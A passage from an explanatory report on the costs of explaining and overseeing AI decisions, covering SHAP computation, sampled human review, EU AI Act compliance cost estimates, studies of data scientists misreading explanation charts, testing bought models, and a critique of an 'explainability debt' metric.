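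Tree models also have a shortcut. Instead of running the model on thousands of altered inputs, the software goes through each tree and calculates how the available features would affect the path to each end point, or leaf. The work grows roughly with

$$T \times L \times D^2$$

where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the leaves per tree and *D* the depth of a tree. With 500 trees, 32 leaves and a depth of five, one explanation takes about 400,000 basic steps. Running the same model 2,000 times takes about five million. The shortcut also gives exact Shapley values instead of an estimate from a sample. However, its fastest version fills in absent features from the training cases that reached each branch, not from all customers, so a company that switches to it may get different numbers for the same payment.

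The company can save much more by explaining fewer scores. If the model flags 1% of payments and the software explains only those, the two billion runs fall to 20 million. If a customer later asks about a payment that wasn't explained, the company can still calculate an explanation, provided it kept the inputs, the model version and the reference data. It should label that explanation as produced after the decision, since no employee saw it when the decision was made.

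Computing time also matters because emergencies require quick decisions. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, give the example of a radiologist who can't wait for a complete explanation of a stroke patient's scan. They note that organisations often choose a faster explanation of a few important points.

Storing decision records is usually cheap. At two kilobytes per record, a million decisions a day produce 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary drive. An AI agent that logs a megabyte per task would need 500 times as much space for the same number of tasks.

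People's time is much harder to save. Suppose the lender makes 50,000 decisions a week, and staff review 2% of them for six minutes each. The 1,000 reviews take 100 hours, which is nearly three full-time jobs at 35 hours a week. Reviewing every decision for six minutes would take about 143 people. Even at 40 seconds per decision, it would take about 16, so the lender would spend more than five times as much on hurried approvals as on careful reviews of 2% of decisions.

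Reviewing a 2% sample corrects few mistakes. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, there are 2,500 errors a week, and a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of them. But reviewers can use the sample to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, if they recognise the errors, and this may be enough for a safety team to notice that the model is getting worse. The lender could instead pick 300 cases at random and 700 that look risky, such as refusals close to the limit. It would probably find more errors, but its estimate of the overall rate would be less precise because only the 300 random cases represent all decisions.

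### What the official estimates leave out

The best-known official figures for the EU predate the final AI Act. They come from a cost study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners carried out for the European Commission in late 2020. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the study estimated that keeping an average AI product compliant would cost about €30,000 a year, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* gives a breakdown that appears to come from the same study. Human oversight accounts for €7,764 of the €29,277 total, and documentation and record-keeping for €4,390.

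These amounts suit a lightly used system. At an assumed wage of €32 an hour, €7,764 pays for 243 hours a year, or less than five hours a week. Reviewing the lender's sample takes 100 hours a week, which would cost about €166,000 a year. The lender might pay for some of that review even without the Act, but an average per product is still a poor guide to costs for a deployer with a heavy caseload.

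The average also excludes the large fixed cost of a quality management system, the set of procedures a provider must have for building and checking its products. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of an entirely new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Commission staff left this cost out of the official impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already had a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) therefore warns readers to treat the CEPS study and the impact assessment as separate sources.

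CEPS had reason to object when critics used its figures to claim a cost of more than €30 billion to the European economy. That calculation applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. The full 17% also applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. But new companies are the most likely to be in that position. A new company with one product has to recover the whole €71,400 for upkeep from that product's sales, compared with €3,570 per product for a company with 20.

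Evidence on how small organisations manage explanation and review comes mostly from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It reports that startups find it harder than large technology companies to get support for responsible AI work. People in small firms saw the value of testing for bias and explaining their models, but the pressure to keep the business alive left them little time for either. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act reduces the burden somewhat by letting more companies use simplified technical documentation.

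### Reading an explanation is a skill

More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that people responsible for this work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. These studies cover fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanations. Of them, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so the count mostly reflects what people said about their jobs. The review also found progress, with studies since 2023 more often describing explanation as a routine part of development, and some firms adapting SHAP and LIME to the people who will read the results. But recent studies still report specialists who misread the output of such tools or trust it too much.

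An early experiment in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) shows how this can happen. Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company models that predicted whether people had high incomes. Six worked with an additive model and its charts, and five with SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had built common problems into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless developer might do with missing values. The charts therefore showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38.

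Only four of the eleven questioned the jump. One participant admitted not knowing the reason but decided the chart "makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP because it was public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not rate it significantly less ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents considered their model ready to some degree. Those who saw the additive model read its charts more accurately, and with less mental effort, than those who saw SHAP charts.

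The participants had never worked with this model before and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they were trained in machine learning and had a tutorial available. A lender can't assume that a loan officer will do better just because he sees the same chart every day.

### Different training for developers, validators and overseers

| Role | What the person must be able to do | A practical test |
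|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choose an explanation method and reference values that fit the question, and trace odd results to the data | Find out why predicted income jumps at age 38 |
| Validator | Judge independently whether the explanation reflects the model | Spot a chart with rearranged feature names |
| Frontline overseer | Compare the output with evidence about the case, override it and report patterns | Catch planted errors without overturning correct outputs |

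A loan officer needs to know that the 15 points a chart assigns to an applicant's debt are not how much her risk would fall if she paid it off, and that the chart does not show whose debt it is. He does not need to know how to calculate the Shapley values behind the chart. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend training officers to compare the AI's reasons with their usual criteria and to record how those reasons affected the decision.

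Experience in the field can also mislead an overseer. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which lay people's trust depended on how accurately an explanation reflected the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. An officer's training should therefore include wrong decisions accompanied by sensible-looking charts.

Staff need to communicate across roles as well as be skilled in their own. Deng and colleagues found that technical staff often struggle to present SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance officers, who in turn struggle to convert policies into instructions for engineers. Bank supervisors have a similar problem when they judge the explanations that banks submit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call training them "no trivial task", since even readable models can be hard to understand.

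### When the deployer buys its model

A lender that buys its model usually cannot see the training data or the model's internal workings, so it has to train its validators for a different job. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that providers may refuse to explain a proprietary model even where the law requires an independent party to validate it. The problem is especially common with language models, because financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to build their own.

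The lender can still test the model from outside. It can change one input at a time, compare the outputs with those of its own simple model, and measure errors on past loans. These tests show how the model behaves in the cases the lender tries, but they may miss faults in other cases. The lender also has to repeat them whenever the provider updates the model.

Such testing can be expensive if the provider charges for every run. At a tenth of a cent per run, an explanation that needs 2,000 runs costs €2. Explaining all 50,000 weekly decisions would cost €100,000. Explaining only the 1,000 that staff review would cost €2,000, compared with €3,200 for the reviewers' time at €32 an hour.

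When one company builds on another's general model, each may lack something it needs to find a fault. Deng and colleagues describe how the model's developer may have no access to real users' data, while the company that builds on the model knows little about its design. A third organisation may even hold the sensitive data that a company needs to check its system for bias.

A deployer therefore has to settle much of this before it signs the contract. The most useful terms would give it notice of updates, access to old versions for investigating complaints, a number of test runs, the settings of any explanation software and a right to audit. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. For general-purpose models in the EU, a code of practice helps somewhat by providing a standard form that lists the information developers should share.

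A deployer can also make a bought language model's answers easier to check without seeing inside the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention systems that give the model relevant documents and aim to confine its answers to them. Staff can then check an answer against those documents, although the model may still misread or omit something.

### What manual checking costs in regulated industries

Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten engineers from industries such as aerospace, cars and medical devices. The engineers had used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. The tools could produce a first draft within minutes, but they didn't show why a diagram included one component and left out another.

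The engineers compared the drafts with the requirements by hand. They held review meetings, logged recurring mistakes and, in several teams, linked every element of a diagram to the sentence it came from. A telecoms engineer said a design phase planned for two weeks had taken nearly six because of this checking. Another said his team spent longer checking the output than it would have spent drawing the diagrams. Some organisations added a separate checking phase to their project plans. Three of the ten engineers had stopped using the tools.

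The engineers blamed these delays on missing explanations, but in many of their examples the tool simply made an error. One tool left out a pause that was clearly stated in the requirements, and others confused a load balancer in a power grid with one in a computer network. Explanations would not stop a tool from making such mistakes, and someone would still have to look for them. The ten engineers were also volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, and the delay from two weeks to six was one person's account of one project.

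Better explanations could still make checking faster. The feature the engineers wanted most was automatic source tracing, which would let them click on a component and see the requirement behind it. One engineer thought this could save days or even weeks. But source tracing would not reveal a missing component, because there would be nothing to click on. To find omissions, the tool would also have to show, for each requirement, where the diagram meets it, as some teams were already doing by hand.

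### Measuring "explainability debt"

Organisations also have to notice when explanations get worse after a system goes into use. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) proposes measuring this as "explainability debt", the share of decisions that a system cannot explain to a required standard. The name comes from technical debt, the future work programmers create by taking shortcuts.

Each explanation gets a quality score:

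$$Q = 0.5\,C + 0.3\,A + 0.2\,S$$

Here *C* is the share of the variation in the predictions that the eight leading features account for. *A* is the agreement between SHAP's and LIME's rankings, and *S* is the similarity of explanations for comparable decisions from one week to the next. A decision counts towards the debt if its best available explanation scores below 0.75.

Pathak applied the measure to a bank's fraud detection system by sampling 500 decisions a week. Over a year, the debt score reportedly rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the system's accuracy stayed at 98.46%. Pathak concludes that the bank could have predicted its failure in an audit six months ahead.

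The published figures do not support this conclusion. A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week, not the 0.008 the forecast uses. The final score is also below the 0.25 limit that Pathak says the system crossed. Transactions above $10,000 supposedly made up 12% of the total and 78% of the debt, but 78% of 0.23 is 18% of all transactions, which is more than the bank had in that category. Oversampling large transactions does not resolve the conflict, because they made up at least 40% of the weekly sample and, at their reported failure rate of 62%, would alone have pushed the overall score to about 0.25.

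An explanation that scores 0.9 for *C*, 0.3 for *A* and 0.8 for *S* gets a total quality score of 0.70, so the decision counts as unexplained, even though SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong. A high score also doesn't show that anyone can use the explanation to catch a mistake.

Two of the proposal's ideas are still practical. The first is regular sampling, since explaining 500 decisions at 2,000 runs each takes only a million runs. The second is reporting results separately for different kinds of decision, which can reveal a problem that an average hides. The lender could use the same sampling scheme to measure something more useful, such as the share of decisions that a colleague can reconstruct from the records. At six minutes each, 500 of these checks a week would take 50 hours, so the lender might do them monthly.

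### What the remedies would cut

A simpler model can make explanation and review easier. A scorecard needs no extra runs to explain its output, validators have no separate explanation method to test, and Kaur and colleagues' survey suggests that staff would make fewer mistakes in reading it. But someone has to build and maintain the scorecard, and it can't replace a language model that reads documents. It also doesn't reduce the time an officer needs to read bank statements.

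Standard documentation mainly saves time on validation. Suppose a provider has 100 customers, and each spends 40 hours finding out the same facts about the provider's model, or 4,000 hours in total. A document that takes the provider 200 hours to write could replace much of that work. That saving disappears if nobody updates the document when the model changes. Deng and colleagues report that firms often have no clear owner for such documents, and that employees fear the documents will become a box-ticking exercise.

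Shared software cuts engineering costs because firms don't each have to write their own. It can also spread mistakes, as Kaur and colleagues found when people trusted a tool because it was popular. Deng and colleagues recommend building guidance into the tools, including what a measure means and when it fails. They also want more tools designed for particular kinds of work. Only 19 of the 161 studies they reviewed had proposed one.

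Training takes staff time before it saves anything. Two days for each of 200 loan officers would take 2,800 hours, as much time as the lender's sample reviews take in 28 weeks. The lender could start with a small group, test them with planted errors before and after the course, and train the rest only if the group improves. Deng and colleagues found that people also learn on the job from mentors and coworkers, so formal courses are not the only option.

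Technical standards could save firms from interpreting vague legal requirements themselves. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification, describes approaches to explainability and the needs of different groups. It helps a lender and its provider agree on what the provider should deliver, but it does not set a score that every explanation must reach. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are still preparing standards for the AI Act, including on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a provider that follows it can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. This would reduce legal uncertainty and some validation work, though large firms can more easily afford to send experts to the committees that write the standards.

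These remedies do little to shorten each review. To do that, the lender would have to change what the reviewer sees, for instance by linking the debt figure to the page of the statement that supports it. If this cut each review from six minutes to four, the weekly sample would take 67 hours instead of 100. The lender could save almost one full-time job's worth of work, or use the same 100 hours to review 1,500 cases.
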